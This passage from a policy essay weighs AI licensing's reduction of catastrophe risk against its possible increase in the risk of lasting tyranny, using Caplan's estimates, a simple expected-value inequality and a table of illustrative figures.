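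Caplan doubted that better surveillance alone would make these regimes last longer, because they could already frighten a population by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. He thought the real threat to them came from hidden sceptics within the ruling party, so he worried more about technology that could find those sceptics, such as brain scans, or keep a dictator alive. AI may partly substitute for such technology. Officials in Xinjiang already used the IJOP to choose exemplary party members, and a language model could search every message a rising official had written for signs of doubt. Forethought suggests that AI could also go on pursuing a ruler's goals indefinitely.

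Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand (Econlib 2008). He warned that people who turn to world government to prevent other catastrophes could bring this one about. Plan A stops well short of world government and predicts about ten leading companies in three to six countries. But it asks the two strongest states to control a technology together, which leaves fewer places outside their reach.

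### The estimates that decide between them

A simple comparison shows where the two sides part. Let *p* be the probability of an AI catastrophe without licensing, and *r* the share of that risk that licensing would remove. Let *t* be the amount by which licensing would raise the probability of lasting tyranny, and *b* how bad such a tyranny would be, where 1 means as bad as the catastrophe. Leaving aside ordinary costs such as dearer chips, licensing is worth the risk if

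*pr* > *tb*

Here are three sets of invented but defensible estimates:

| | Supporter | Undecided | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe (*p*) | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| Share removed by licensing (*r*) | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Catastrophe risk removed (*pr*) | 2 points | 0.5 points | 0.05 points |
| Badness of tyranny (*b*) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Largest acceptable rise in tyranny risk (*t*) | 4 points | 0.5 points | 0.05 points |

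The supporter can accept 80 times as much added risk of tyranny as the sceptic. If licensing raised the risk from Caplan's estimate of 5% to 5.5%, the undecided person would have no reason to prefer either side. Nobody can estimate the risk precisely enough to distinguish those two figures. Caplan based his judgement on a handful of regimes, called the question one of guesswork, and counted the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one observation.

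The other numbers are no more certain. An AI catastrophe on this scale has never happened, so *p* can't be estimated from past frequency. The value of *r* depends on how many developers would evade the rules and whether other countries would adopt them. Even the sign of *t* is disputed. Krier expects licensing to make tyranny more likely, while Plan A argues that its version would make tyranny less likely by preventing one company or government from pulling ahead. If Plan A is right, reducing the risk of catastrophe would not require accepting a higher risk of tyranny.

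The value of *b* is a moral judgement, so no evidence could settle it. People who think life under a permanent dictatorship is still worth living will set *b* low, while those who think such a dictatorship would be worse than extinction will set it above 1.

People who disagree about *p* and *b* can still agree on some choices between licensing laws. If two laws remove about the same share of the risk, the one that gives officials less room for abuse is better, whatever the estimates of *p* and *b*. For example, a law can limit abuse by keeping emergency orders short and letting only a court extend them.
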